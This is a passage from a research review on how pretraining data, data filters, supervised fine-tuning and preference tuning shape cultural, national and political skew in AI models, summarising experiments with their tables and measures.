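Even in a base model, a correlation with frequency doesn't show that the counted passages caused the behaviour. A country that appears often in documents about food probably also appears often in travel guides, news reports and novels, any of which could have affected the model's answers. If a model has memorised many Mexican dishes, the cause may be recipes that name Mexico, menus that never do, or the total amount of text about the country. To find out, researchers would have to change the passages and retrain the model.

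Tracing also requires the full training text and a way to search it, which is why Li and colleagues and Thaler and colleagues both studied OLMo-7B. As a result, much of this evidence comes from a single small model trained on mostly English text. Li and colleagues found similar results in a later version of OLMo-7B but did not test any other model family. For closed models, researchers can only approximate the counts using a public corpus such as mC4, which contains none of the private or licensed text that a developer may have added.

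The method also works much better for entities than for values. Researchers can search for documents that mention both Japan and miso soup. A model's answer about divorce is harder to trace because it could draw on court reports, novels, religious advice and forum arguments, many of which don't state an opinion in searchable words.

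## Experiments that change the pretraining text

The most direct way to test whether the pretraining text causes cultural skew is to train two models in the same way on different text, so that any consistent difference between them must come from the text. Training each version several times from different random starting points shows how much the results vary by chance.

Experiments that change the pretraining text are rare because each version of the text needs its own pretraining run. One run of the fairly small image model described below took about 40,000 core-hours on Google's TPU chips, and comparing three datasets with three runs each takes nine runs. Researchers therefore use small models and often train only one per dataset, so they can't measure how much of the difference between models is due to chance.

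### English-only and global image captions

The fullest experiment on cultural skew concerns models that match images with captions. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) made three versions of WebLI, Google's collection of images and captions from the web. The first had only the English captions, the second had captions in all languages, and the third had the same captions as the second, with the non-English ones machine-translated into English. Each model trained on 10 billion image-caption pairs, counting repeats.

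In these models, one network turns an image into a vector x and another turns a caption into a vector y. For each combination of image and caption, training reduces the loss

L = log(1 + exp(z(b − t x·y))),

where z is 1 if the caption belongs to the image and −1 if it doesn't, and t and b are numbers the model learns. This pushes x·y up for true pairs and down for false ones. To name the object in a new photo, the model compares the photo's vector with the vectors for a list of labels and picks the closest.

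Four of the tests use images or concepts from many cultures. Dollar Street has household objects from 63 countries, GLDv2 has landmarks from 84, GeoDE has common objects from six world regions, and MaRVL has concepts chosen by native speakers of five languages. ImageNet and COCO, the standard tests, use images mostly from Western countries. The table gives accuracy in percent. For the last two columns, the researchers removed about 60% of the data with a quality filter, then trained one model per version on a billion pairs.

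| Test | English only | Global | Global, translated | English only, quality-filtered | Global, translated, quality-filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 48.52 | 48.82 | 49.96 | 46.05 | 48.28 |
| GLDv2 landmarks | 43.84 | 46.18 | 49.46 | 28.21 | 30.67 |
| GeoDE | 91.82 | 92.00 | 92.84 | 90.53 | 90.57 |
| MaRVL | 68.30 | 69.09 | 69.96 | not reported | not reported |
| ImageNet | 70.36 | 66.81 | 68.23 | 66.96 | 66.32 |
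| COCO, finding the caption for an image | 59.28 | 55.81 | 54.00 | 56.72 | 52.80 |

The translated global data improved results on all four culturally diverse tests and worsened them on both standard ones, and all of these differences were statistically significant. The pattern was similar after quality filtering, except that GeoDE results hardly changed and the drop on ImageNet shrank to 0.6 points. With only one model per version, a drop that small could be chance.

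The translated version is the most informative because its captions are all in English, like those in the English-only version. Its advantage must therefore come from the images and what their captions describe, rather than the language of the text. A filter that keeps only captions originally written in English discards most pictures of Iranian towers and Brazilian churches. One English-only model labelled Iran's Milad Tower as the CN Tower in Canada.

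Accuracy on Dollar Street rose for images from regions such as Africa and South America but fell for those from North America and Europe. The accuracy gap between images from the richest and poorest households narrowed from 32.5 points to 27.4.

Without translation, the global data helped less, probably because the test labels were in English. Pouget and colleagues write that it beat English-only data by a significant margin on all four diverse tests, but its leads on Dollar Street and GeoDE were within the margin of error. When the researchers used only the image vectors to predict the country where a GeoDE photo was taken, with up to 25 example photos per country, both global versions reached about 37% accuracy, compared with 23% for the English-only one.

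A larger collection also helps with rare cultural content. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) compared one pass through 100 billion image-text pairs with ten passes through 10 billion, using the same amount of computation. The larger collection raised accuracy at guessing the country of a Dollar Street photo from 35.9% to 41.7%, while scores on Western-oriented tests barely changed. It helped much less with naming Dollar Street objects, where the largest model's error rate fell from 48.6% to 47.4%.

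Wang and colleagues also report that filtering with CLIP reduced cultural diversity. But their CLIP-filtered dataset contained only English captions, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the quality filter from that of the choice of language.

### How benchmarks favour English data

Developers usually choose a filter by training models on several filtered datasets and keeping the filter whose model scores best. The results in *No Filter* imply that developers who judge by ImageNet and COCO will choose English-only data, even if they have no preference for Western content. Their scores won't reflect the model's worse performance on African or South American images. Developers of language models could make the same mistake if they choose filters by English benchmarks about mostly Western subjects.

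The trade-off can be avoided. In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024), Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues started with 128 million image-caption pairs, about a third of them in English. They translated all the captions into English and kept the pairs whose image and caption matched best. A model trained on this selection scored 32.9% on ImageNet, compared with 28.3% for a model trained on the best English-only selection. In its worst GeoDE region, the first model scored 70.9%, compared with 66.6% for the English-only model in its own worst region.

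The gain came from the different images that the filter selected once English captions had lost their advantage, rather than from translation alone. When the researchers selected images using the original captions and translated the captions afterwards, ImageNet accuracy fell from 31.6% to 30.4%. The two studies' ImageNet results may differ because of dataset size. The English-only selection from this small pool had 16 million pairs, whereas *No Filter* drew on billions, so leaving out other languages removed less data that would have helped it.

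The order of the data also matters. Pouget and colleagues trained some models on English pairs for the first two-thirds of training and translated global pairs for the last third. These models scored 49.2% on landmarks, almost the same as models trained on global pairs throughout. Models trained in the reverse order, with global pairs for the first two-thirds, scored 45.3%, only 1.5 points above the English-only models, though they matched those models' ImageNet accuracy. On landmarks, later global training nearly made up for an English-only start, although the researchers conclude that it can't. If language models behave similarly, text from late in pretraining could affect their skew more than its share of the data suggests.

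All of these experiments measure how well vision-language models recognise images, so they are evidence about knowledge and entities, not values.

### Quality and toxicity filters on text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran the closest equivalent for text filters in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretraining 28 language models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of two English collections, C4 and the Pile. Their quality filter, which Google had used for its PaLM and GLaM models, favours pages that resemble Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites.

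Removing the 9% of C4 that a quality filter scored lowest improved average performance on question-answering tests by 2.5%, and removing 54% still improved it by 0.7%. Removing the most toxic 39% lowered performance by 2.7%. The toxicity filter made models less likely to write toxic text but worse at recognising it, while the quality filter made them more likely to write it and better at recognising it.

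These benefits help explain why developers filter so heavily. But the kinds of text a filter rated highly did not reliably predict what the model would do well. Every quality filter worsened performance on questions about books, by 2.2% to 6.7%, even though the filter's standard of quality included books. This is another reason not to infer a model's cultural knowledge from a filter's removal rates.

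The researchers fine-tuned every model on the test tasks before scoring it, so these differences persisted through at least some later training. In another experiment, they pretrained models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022 and tested them on dated tasks, such as classifying news articles. A one-year mismatch between the pretraining text and the test lowered scores by 0.4 points on average, even when the fine-tuning examples came from the same year as the test. A one-year mismatch in the fine-tuning examples lowered scores by 2.8 points. Pretraining text can therefore have effects that fine-tuning doesn't remove, though in this case the fine-tuning examples mattered more.

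Longpre and colleagues trained only one model per setting and used only English text. None of their tests measured values or knowledge of different cultures, so the study shows that filters change a model's behaviour, but not that they make it more Western.

### Continued pretraining on partisan text

Continued pretraining, in which researchers train an existing model further on text of their choice, takes less compute than training from scratch. However, it shows only how new text changes what a model has already learned, not what happens when one body of text replaces another. AceGPT's Arabic training, for example, started from an English-heavy model.

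Continued pretraining has produced the best evidence that text can change expressed opinions. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further trained two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of similar size, each containing left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit. They gave the models the political compass test, which has 62 statements on subjects such as whether a mother's first duty is to be a homemaker. RoBERTa fills gaps in sentences, so the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to words like "agree" and "oppose". The test's social scale runs from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative).

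Further training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most other shifts were much smaller. On average, the Reddit collections moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and the news collections by 0.64. Adding more text and training for more passes did not push the scores to the extremes. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that the original pretraining is hard to override, although their added collections may have been too small.

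Some of the effect remained after further training. The researchers fine-tuned the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, using the same examples for each. The two left-leaning versions correctly classified about 90% of the examples aimed at Black people, and the right-leaning ones 88% to 89%. Only the partisan text differed between them, so it probably caused this small gap.

This result is fairly indirect evidence about Western skew. Feng and colleagues chose text for its political slant, whereas an ordinary increase in Arabic or Hindi text would add recipes, football reports and product pages along with opinions. A shift from American conservatism to American liberalism also does not bring a model closer to the views common in Jordan or Ghana, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the test concentrates on Western debates.

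### Transfer of cultural knowledge between languages

If a model could use everything it learned in any language, the share of each language in the training text would matter less than the subjects covered. Zhang, Liao and Feng (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Cultural Knowledge*, tested whether cultural knowledge transfers between languages in a model of 0.5 billion parameters. They trained it from scratch on English Wikipedia with all non-Latin characters removed, then continued its pretraining in Korean, Chinese, Tibetan or Mongolian.

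For each language, the researchers trained two versions of a model on the same text, which included sentences and their English translations. For one version, they put each sentence next to its translation so the model could learn to connect the two languages. For the other, they scattered the sentences and translations separately through the text. If the first version does better on questions about, say, Tibetan customs, the gain should come from knowledge crossing between languages and not just from better Tibetan.

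Knowledge of Korean and Han Chinese culture transferred in both directions between English and the local language, while knowledge of Tibetan and Mongolian culture transferred into English much more clearly than out of it. Zhang and colleagues think the difference comes from how often the facts appear in each language's text. A document in their Tibetan collection was about 60 times as likely as an English one to contain the Tibetan facts in the test, while for Han Chinese facts the rates were almost equal. Facts that transferred from English also appeared more often in the English text, 9.0 times on average compared with 4.2 for all facts. The researchers varied where translations were placed but not how often the facts appeared, so the evidence for this explanation is correlational.

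The accuracies were also very low. Guessing gives 25% on four-option questions like the published example, and the Korean scores on questions in Korean stayed between about 23% and 27%. With 276 to 598 questions per culture, the sampling error on a single score is roughly two points. The evidence for transfer into Korean is therefore weak, though the Mongolian scores rose much further above chance.

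In a more recent experiment, *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) deleted all mentions of chosen entities from Persian text, then continued pretraining an English model on that text. The model could answer some Persian questions about those entities using what it had learned in English, but it failed on most. English text about Iran may therefore do little to improve a model's answers in Persian. Both experiments test knowledge, and it is unclear whether values transfer between languages in the same way.

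### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have changed a text filter, or the mix of languages or regions in pretraining, and then compared the resulting models' values with those of people in different countries. Recent studies of values mostly test finished models or change later training. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025), for example, uses survey answers, Wikipedia articles and descriptions of social norms to adapt models to ten linguistic and cultural settings. Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned models on the personas those models had portrayed worst.

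Researchers could run a small version of the missing experiment with public data. They could train several models on FineWeb and several on the same number of tokens from FineWeb-Edu, give them all the same fine-tuning, and compare their answers with responses to the World Values Survey. A second comparison could replace half of the English text with Arabic. Testing the models before and after this step of fine-tuning would show whether any difference survived it.

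Cultural skew would be difficult to measure in models small enough to afford to train. Small models trained from scratch follow instructions poorly, which is why Zhang and colleagues used fill-in-the-blank questions, and even large models' survey answers change with the wording of the questions. Comparing the probabilities of the answer options, as Durmus and colleagues did, would avoid the need for written answers. The experiment would still need several wordings of each question and several training runs per dataset to tell an effect of the pretraining text from noise.

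## Comparisons of the same model before and after fine-tuning

Researchers can study what happens after pretraining without paying for a new pretraining run. Many developers of open models release the base model along with the fine-tuned versions made from it, so anyone can give all of them the same test. If a model's skew is S₀ after pretraining, S₁ after supervised fine-tuning and S₂ after preference tuning, then

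S₂ − S₀ = (S₁ − S₀) + (S₂ − S₁),

where the first bracket is the change during supervised fine-tuning and the second is the change during preference tuning. All three versions have the same size, tokeniser and pretraining text, so none of these can explain a difference between them. That removes the main confounders in a comparison between, say, a Chinese model and an American one.

The design is less useful for identifying causes within a stage, because each stage changes several things at once, including the format of the answers. Developers also don't always release the version between the two stages, and without it researchers can measure only the total change.

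### Questioning a base model

A base model continues text, so it may follow a survey question with another survey question or a journalist's comment on the results. Researchers usually avoid this by listing lettered answers, adding the opening words of a reply ("my answer would be") and comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each letter as the next token. They then rescale these probabilities to add up to 100%.

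Rescaling can make noise look like an opinion. If a model gives A a probability of 0.0003 and B 0.0001, with nearly all the rest on other words, the rescaled answer is 75% A and 25% B. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, checked for this in nine early models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The answer letters typically received at least 30% of the probability on average, and notably more in the fine-tuned models.

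Even a model that answers at random will resemble some countries' survey answers more than others. On one survey question about the morality of drinking alcohol, 86% of Jordanians chose "morally unacceptable", while Americans split mainly between "not a moral issue" (47%) and "morally acceptable" (33%). A model that gave each of the four options a 25% probability would have a similarity of about 0.90 with the Americans and 0.70 with the Jordanians, only because the Americans were more divided. On a question that divided Jordanians more than Americans, the same model would be more similar to the Jordanians.

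Fine-tuned models tend to be overconfident, and overconfidence alone can widen the measured gap between countries. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it assigned a probability of 1.35% to the economy. Among survey respondents, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

### Opinions, dialects and languages

Ryan and colleagues compared nine models with about 7 billion parameters each. Two were base models (Llama 2 and Mistral), three were supervised fine-tuned versions, and four were preference-tuned chat models: Llama 2 Chat, Tülu 2 DPO, Starling and Zephyr. Meta did not release the intermediate version of Llama 2 Chat, so the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning can't be separated for that model.

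To measure opinions, they used the 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that had responses from the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia. For each country except the United States, they subtracted the model's similarity to that country from its similarity to the United States. The table gives these differences for Llama 2, multiplied by 100.

| Lead of US over | Llama 2 (base) | Llama 2 Chat | Change |
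|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 | +4.2 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 | +1.7 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 | +6.0 |

The other chat models showed similar trends. Every model was closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion before fine-tuning, and closer to American opinion afterwards. The models were closer to American opinion than to opinion in Germany, Australia and Brazil, which the researchers count as Western here, and fine-tuning hardly changed this gap.

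Because the pretraining text was the same before and after, post-training must have caused these shifts, but they may not all be shifts in opinion. If the base models' answers were close to random, their small American leads mostly reflect how divided opinion is in each country. In that case, the pretraining text could have contained a Western lean that became measurable only once the models had learned to answer questions.

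The study's test of English dialects has a similar weakness. Ryan and colleagues used transcripts of American, Indian and Nigerian players in a game where one player gives clues and the other guesses a secret word. They cut each transcript just before the correct guess and had the model supply the word. The base models were right only about 5% (Llama 2) or 8% (Mistral) of the time, with a gap of about one point between dialects. After fine-tuning, the gap was as large as 17.1 points.

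Most of that gap appeared during supervised fine-tuning. The version of Mistral that became Zephyr gained 29.3 points on American conversations, 20.3 on Nigerian ones and 15.2 on Indian ones. The version that became Starling gained 36.3, 27.9 and 20.3. Preference tuning then changed little, although it significantly raised Zephyr's score on American conversations. But Mistral scored only 5% to 8% before fine-tuning, so its scores could not have differed by 17 points. It may already have understood American players better after pretraining but played the game too poorly for this to affect its score.

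The languages in the fine-tuning data help explain the models' skill in those languages. Tülu's developers meant to train on English, but 13.1% of the examples were in other languages. Of the non-English examples whose source was traced, over four-fifths came from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. After fine-tuning, Tülu improved on a reading comprehension test in all nine languages tested. On a second test, which involved finding answers in a passage, it improved in six of the nine. Zephyr, whose fine-tuning data was 99.9% English, got significantly worse on the second test in six languages. All four chat models got worse on this test in Bengali. Tülu's data contained only 71 Bengali samples among about 1.3 million, and Zephyr's had none.

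Both Tülu's and Zephyr's opinions moved towards those of the United States relative to those of Jordan, China and Nigeria, so greater language skill did not prevent the shift. The comparison is limited because the two have different base models and their preference tuning used the same GPT-4 ratings. It still suggests that a small share of other languages in the fine-tuning examples is not enough to prevent a model's opinions from shifting.

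Two Chinese models, Qwen1.5 and Yi, gave similar results. After fine-tuning, neither had moved closer to Chinese opinion relative to American opinion, and Yi had moved further away. Yi had no preference tuning, and Ryan and colleagues write that its fine-tuning examples included a dataset almost entirely in Chinese. Therefore, even when a Chinese developer fine-tunes a model on Chinese-language examples, a shift towards Chinese opinion isn't guaranteed.

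### The Starling reward model

Ryan and colleagues also examined the reward model that had scored one of the chat models' answers. They collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as "Which country has the best flag?", and wrote a template answer for each. They then inserted 181 countries into every template and ranked the countries by the reward model's score, reversing the order for negative questions such as which country has the worst food.

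The reward model's ranking closely matched American opinion. In 2017, Gallup asked American adults how favourably they viewed about 20 countries, and the model's order for those countries had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the poll's. The correlation with a 2023 poll was 0.85. But the full ranking did not consistently favour Western countries. Morocco came first, ahead of the United States, and Botswana, Senegal and Tunisia were in the top ten. The United Kingdom was 23rd, and Germany was just below Jordan.

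To test whether a language model simply absorbs its reward model's preferences, Ryan and colleagues ranked the countries for all nine language models by the probability each model assigned to the completed sentences. Starling's ranking correlated poorly with that of its own reward model and closely with those of the other models built on Mistral. The Llama 2 models' rankings also resembled one another. The researchers conclude that preference tuning left these preferences as they were after pretraining, probably because the tuning seldom involved questions about countries.

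The probability of a sentence is a rough measure of preference. A model may assign a higher probability to "Japan has the best flag" than to the same sentence about Kyrgyzstan because Japan is a more common word, or because the tokeniser splits Kyrgyzstan into more pieces. Models built on the same base share a tokeniser and most of their knowledge of word frequencies, so their rankings of countries could agree even if fine-tuning had changed their preferences.

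### Differences between groups of Americans

Santurkar and colleagues looked for similar shifts within the United States. They gave nine models 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. They scored similarity as 1 minus the normalised Wasserstein distance, so a model that exactly matches a group's answers scores 1.

The base models were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's fine-tuned models were relatively closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people. The table compares one of OpenAI's base models with its most recent fine-tuned model in the study.

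| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (fine-tuned) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |

The fine-tuned model was less like all of these groups, including wealthy people and liberals. It favours those two only in the sense that its similarity to them fell by less. Much of the drop probably comes from overconfidence, because text-davinci-003 typically gave one option more than 99% of the probability. On contentious topics, its answers came close to the most common view among liberals and moderates but did not reflect the disagreement within those groups. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

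This is also not a strict before-and-after comparison, because OpenAI built text-davinci-002, the predecessor of text-davinci-003, on a different model, code-davinci-002. The two columns may therefore differ in pretraining as well as fine-tuning.

AI21's fine-tuned model was a closer match to its predecessor, j1-grande, and its opinions barely changed. Its similarity fell from 0.825 to 0.813 for the lowest-income group and from 0.794 to 0.790 for the highest-income group. This is a counterexample to the idea that fine-tuning always moves a model towards the views of educated liberals, although Santurkar and colleagues warn that j1-grande may itself have had some fine-tuning.

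Fine-tuning also shifts more recent models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested whether models put a person's own preference ahead of a cultural norm. Fine-tuning made Llama much more likely to do so and Qwen slightly more likely, but it made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the norm.

Durmus and colleagues found that the amount of RLHF had little effect on whose opinions their model resembled. This does not conflict with the results above, because they varied the length of RLHF, and any shift during supervised fine-tuning would have happened before RLHF began.

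### Variation within countries

The clearest stage-by-stage comparison concerns how varied a model's answers are when it plays people from different countries. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tested the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and three successive versions of Tülu 3, which AI2 built from it. Each model received short descriptions of real World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries, including their religion and broad values, and predicted their answers to six questions. The main measure is

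σᵣ = σ(predicted answers) / σ(real answers),

where σ is the standard deviation among people in one country answering one question. A value of 1 means that the simulated people differ from one another as much as the real ones do.

The base model's average was 1.21 for five Western countries (Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States) and 1.22 for the other seven. After supervised fine-tuning, the averages were 0.81 and 0.43. Later stages changed them little, to 0.83 and 0.45 in the final version. Supervised fine-tuning removed much more of the variation among people from the other seven countries, such as Nigerians and Indonesians, than among people from the Western countries, such as Germans.

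The base model's equal scores may hide differences in how well it represented the 12 countries. Its simulated people varied more than real people, and random errors add variation in every country. Its predictions were right 50.3% of the time, compared with 52.6% for always giving the most common answer to each question. Supervised fine-tuning may have removed noise and exposed a gap that was already there.

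Ziaei did not measure whether the simulated Nigerians became more like Americans. In most of the fine-tuned models tested, the average size of the errors was about the same for Western and other countries, so the models could be equally accurate on average while treating Nigerians as more alike than they are. The gap was also much smaller in Qwen 3.5 models, at 0.08 or less before any training on survey answers.

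### Disputes between countries

*It's the humans, not the data*, by Stuart Bladon and Brinnae Bent, makes a stronger claim about post-training. The study compared seven base models with their chat versions. Three came from Western companies (Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 4) and four from Chinese ones (Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2, Yi 1.5 and GLM 4). All were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

The researchers wrote 79 scenarios about disputes between two unnamed countries. In one, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that entered its airspace and says the incursion was deliberate. They inserted the names of 28 pairs of countries and asked the models which side had acted more justifiably, then which had acted less justifiably. For most of the analysis, they used the 31 scenarios in which the models usually named different countries in answer to the two questions, as a real preference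 would require.

They put each question twice, with the countries in both orders. When China was one of the two, its score was

½ [ln(P(A)/P(B)) with China as A + ln(P(B)/P(A)) with China as B].

A score of 0 is neutral, +1 means odds of 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means odds of about 20 to 1. All three Western models moved against China after pretraining, by between 0.72 and 2.04. The table gives the scores for the Chinese models.

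| Model | Base | Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Qwen's base model was close to neutral, while its chat version favoured China by about 18 to 1. The preference persisted in several checks. When the researchers instructed the chat model to be as neutral as possible, its score on the first question fell from +3.09 to +1.37 but stayed positive. The chat model also favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, and disfavoured one called Bretherland. This is good evidence that post-training can give a model a strong national preference that its base model did not show on the same test.

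### The case for a general pattern

Six of the seven models moved towards what Bladon and Bent consider the model developer's side. If each direction were equally likely, the probability of at least six models moving that way would be 8/128. Counting equally lopsided results in the opposite direction doubles this to 0.125, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. A second test, which also accounts for the size of each shift, gives a probability of 0.032. Seven models are too few for either result to be conclusive.

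Two of the seven also have unreliable starting points. GLM's base model already leaned strongly against China, and the researchers suspect that its developer included some fine-tuning data before release. Mistral's base model gave the letters A and B a combined probability of only 0.0004, so the rescaled answers mean very little. Without these two, the count is four of five, and the same calculation gives 0.375.

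A neutral score from the remaining base models is also hard to interpret. Most of them gave nearly all the probability to A and B, so they answered in the right format. But a model that always chose A would score exactly 0 because the two orders cancel out. A base model could also have a preference that it doesn't connect with the question. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they can't rule out such latent preferences, and that post-training might make an existing preference visible to the test rather than create it.

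The Western models also do not clearly favour their developers' own countries. The count treats any move against China as a move towards the West. But in English, the French company Mistral's chat model scored −1.46 on a similar measure for France, and it favoured France only when the prompts were in French (+0.45). The three Western chat models were least opposed to China when the other country was the United States. If Llama and Gemma had learned to side with the United States, their opposition to China should have been strongest in that comparison.

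The answer format also affects the scores. When the chat models could explain their reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing, Qwen's preference for China fell from +2.91 to +0.84, while Gemma's score went from −1.01 to −4.65. The direction stayed the same for six of the seven models, but the size of a shift measured without reasoning may be a poor indicator of what users see.

The study's design does not fully support its title. Post-training uses example answers, which are data, as well as human or automated ratings. Bladon and Bent had no intermediate versions of the model, so they could not tell whether supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning or safety training was responsible. They also could not tell whether anyone at Alibaba intended the result.

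### Favouring a country and sharing its values

Bladon and Bent measured Qwen's attitudes towards countries and found that post-training made it less favourable to the West. It favoured China most strongly against Japan, the United States and France (all above +4) and much less against Indonesia (+0.78). Most research on Western skew instead examines values, knowledge and entities, and results on these may differ from attitudes towards countries. For example, a model can side with China in a dispute over airspace and still answer questions about divorce as Dutch people tend to.

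Qwen's answers to values surveys don't follow the same pattern. The earlier version of Qwen that Ryan and colleagues tested did not move towards Chinese public opinion after fine-tuning, and the Qwen 2.5 models that Nguyen and Ahmad tested fell on the self-expression side of the cultural map. A developer could therefore remove a model's preference for one country in geopolitical disputes without making its values more or less Western, or change how Western its values are without removing that preference.

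### Preferences that survive fine-tuning

Ryan and colleagues' Starling result suggests that preferences between countries come from pretraining and survive fine-tuning. Bladon and Bent conclude that post-training creates or greatly amplifies them. Both could be right, because the studies gave the models different tasks. The Starling test measured the probability a model assigned to sentences about flags, food and holidays. The test of disputes required the model to choose a side and name it, which is much closer to what developers train a chat model to do.

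Ryan and colleagues' explanation for Starling is also consistent with both results. They argue that preference tuning has little effect on subjects that its prompts don't cover. A developer's examples may include many questions about politics, fairness or international conflict but very few about the best flag, in which case fine-tuning would change the model's political answers and leave its choice of flag mostly unchanged. Their results fit this explanation, since the same chat models moved towards American survey opinion but kept their base models' rankings of countries. But nobody has checked it against Qwen's post-training data, which Alibaba has not released. Qwen's preference for an invented country also suggests that fine-tuning can affect answers on subjects far from its examples.

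Running both tests on the same models would help separate these possibilities. Qwen 2.5 is the obvious candidate because its base and chat versions gave such different answers about disputes. If both versions ranked countries similarly by the probability they assigned to Ryan and colleagues' sentences, the studies' results would differ mainly because they measured preference differently. If the chat version ranked China much higher than the base version did, fine-tuning would have changed more of Qwen's associations with countries than of Starling's.

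## Experiments that vary fine-tuning data and starting model

Researchers who run the fine-tuning themselves, instead of comparing released checkpoints, can vary one factor and keep the rest fixed. Repeating the experiment is also practical, because some of the fine-tuning sets described below contain only a few thousand examples. Most of these experiments measure opinions or other tendencies, not how closely a model matches particular countries, so they are stronger evidence about how models acquire values than about Western skew.

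### Stances after supervised fine-tuning

For *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They used either WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers generated by an older OpenAI model. They saved copies of each model during training and tested every copy on 550 questions about 11 topics, including "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" They used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting the topic (here, immigration), opposing it or neutral.

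The researchers used two measures. Drift magnitude is the change in the average probability of a stance between the start and end of a training stage:

M = v(end) − v(start).

Drift time is the fraction of training steps the model needs to come within the 95% confidence interval of that stance's highest or lowest value. For example, if the probability of a neutral answer rises from 0.30 to a peak of 0.70 over 1,000 steps and comes within the peak's confidence interval after 100, the magnitude is 0.40 and the drift time is 0.10.

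Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised its neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Training the same base model on Alpaca raised its neutral stance by only 0.01 and its support for immigration by 0.15. These shifts matched the training examples related to the test questions, of which 72% were neutral in WildChat and 67% were supportive in Alpaca.

The base model was the same, so the choice of examples must have caused the difference. But WildChat is about five times as large as Alpaca and contains much more natural conversation, so the stances in the examples may not explain the whole difference. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat's neutrality came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. If so, GPT-3.5's defaults passed to the fine-tuned models through its answers.

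The researchers deliberately left pretraining out of the study, so their conclusion that supervised fine-tuning mostly sets a model's values applies only to the stages after pretraining. They also measured the model's stances without comparing them to the views of particular countries. A model that becomes neutral on abortion moves away from any country with a clear majority on either side, so a large drift doesn't show whether the model became more Western.

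### Preference data with and without a difference in values

Bhatia and colleagues then applied three kinds of preference tuning to the fine-tuned models. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm in RLHF, penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. DPO also compares the model with its starting point. SimPO drops that comparison and trains the model to score the preferred answer above the rejected one by a fixed margin.

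When trained on two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the models mostly kept the stances they had learned from supervised fine-tuning. The preferred and rejected answers usually expressed similar values and differed more in length, tone or style, so most pairs gave the models little basis for learning to favour one side of a debate.

Some changes were larger, however. SimPO on UltraFeedback raised support for action on climate change by 0.27 and support for immigration by 0.18, slightly more than the 0.15 from supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca.

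To test their explanation, the researchers built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer that supported a value and one that opposed it. When they marked the supportive answers as preferred, DPO raised the smallest Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53. SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO left it unchanged. When they marked the opposing answers as preferred, DPO moved the model only partway towards opposition, because the model had started out more supportive.

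The difference between methods matters for any study of annotators. A team could collect ratings that clearly reflect the annotators' values, train a model with PPO and see almost no effect because the penalty kept the model close to its starting point. Bhatia and colleagues found that a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. The penalty may also partly explain why the amount of RLHF made so little difference in Durmus and colleagues' test.

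### Mixtures of two groups' opinions

WildChat and Alpaca differ in many ways besides the opinions they contain. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by changing only the share of examples that gave each group's answer. They started from the Pew survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used and kept those on which two groups of Americans had different majority answers. The pairs were Democrats and Republicans, people with more and less education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else.

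For each pair of groups, the researchers took half the questions and wrote 25 variations of each to train on. They made eleven versions of the training data, with one group's answers making up 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. The prompts were the same in every version (2,500 for the party data). The researchers trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) and tested them separately on the questions covered in training and on the other half.

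Training followed one of five paths, each beginning with supervised fine-tuning. Some continued with direct preference optimisation (DPO) or with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and learns from those that score above the group's average. The training mixture was balanced at every stage except the last.

The agreement score is

Agr = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂),

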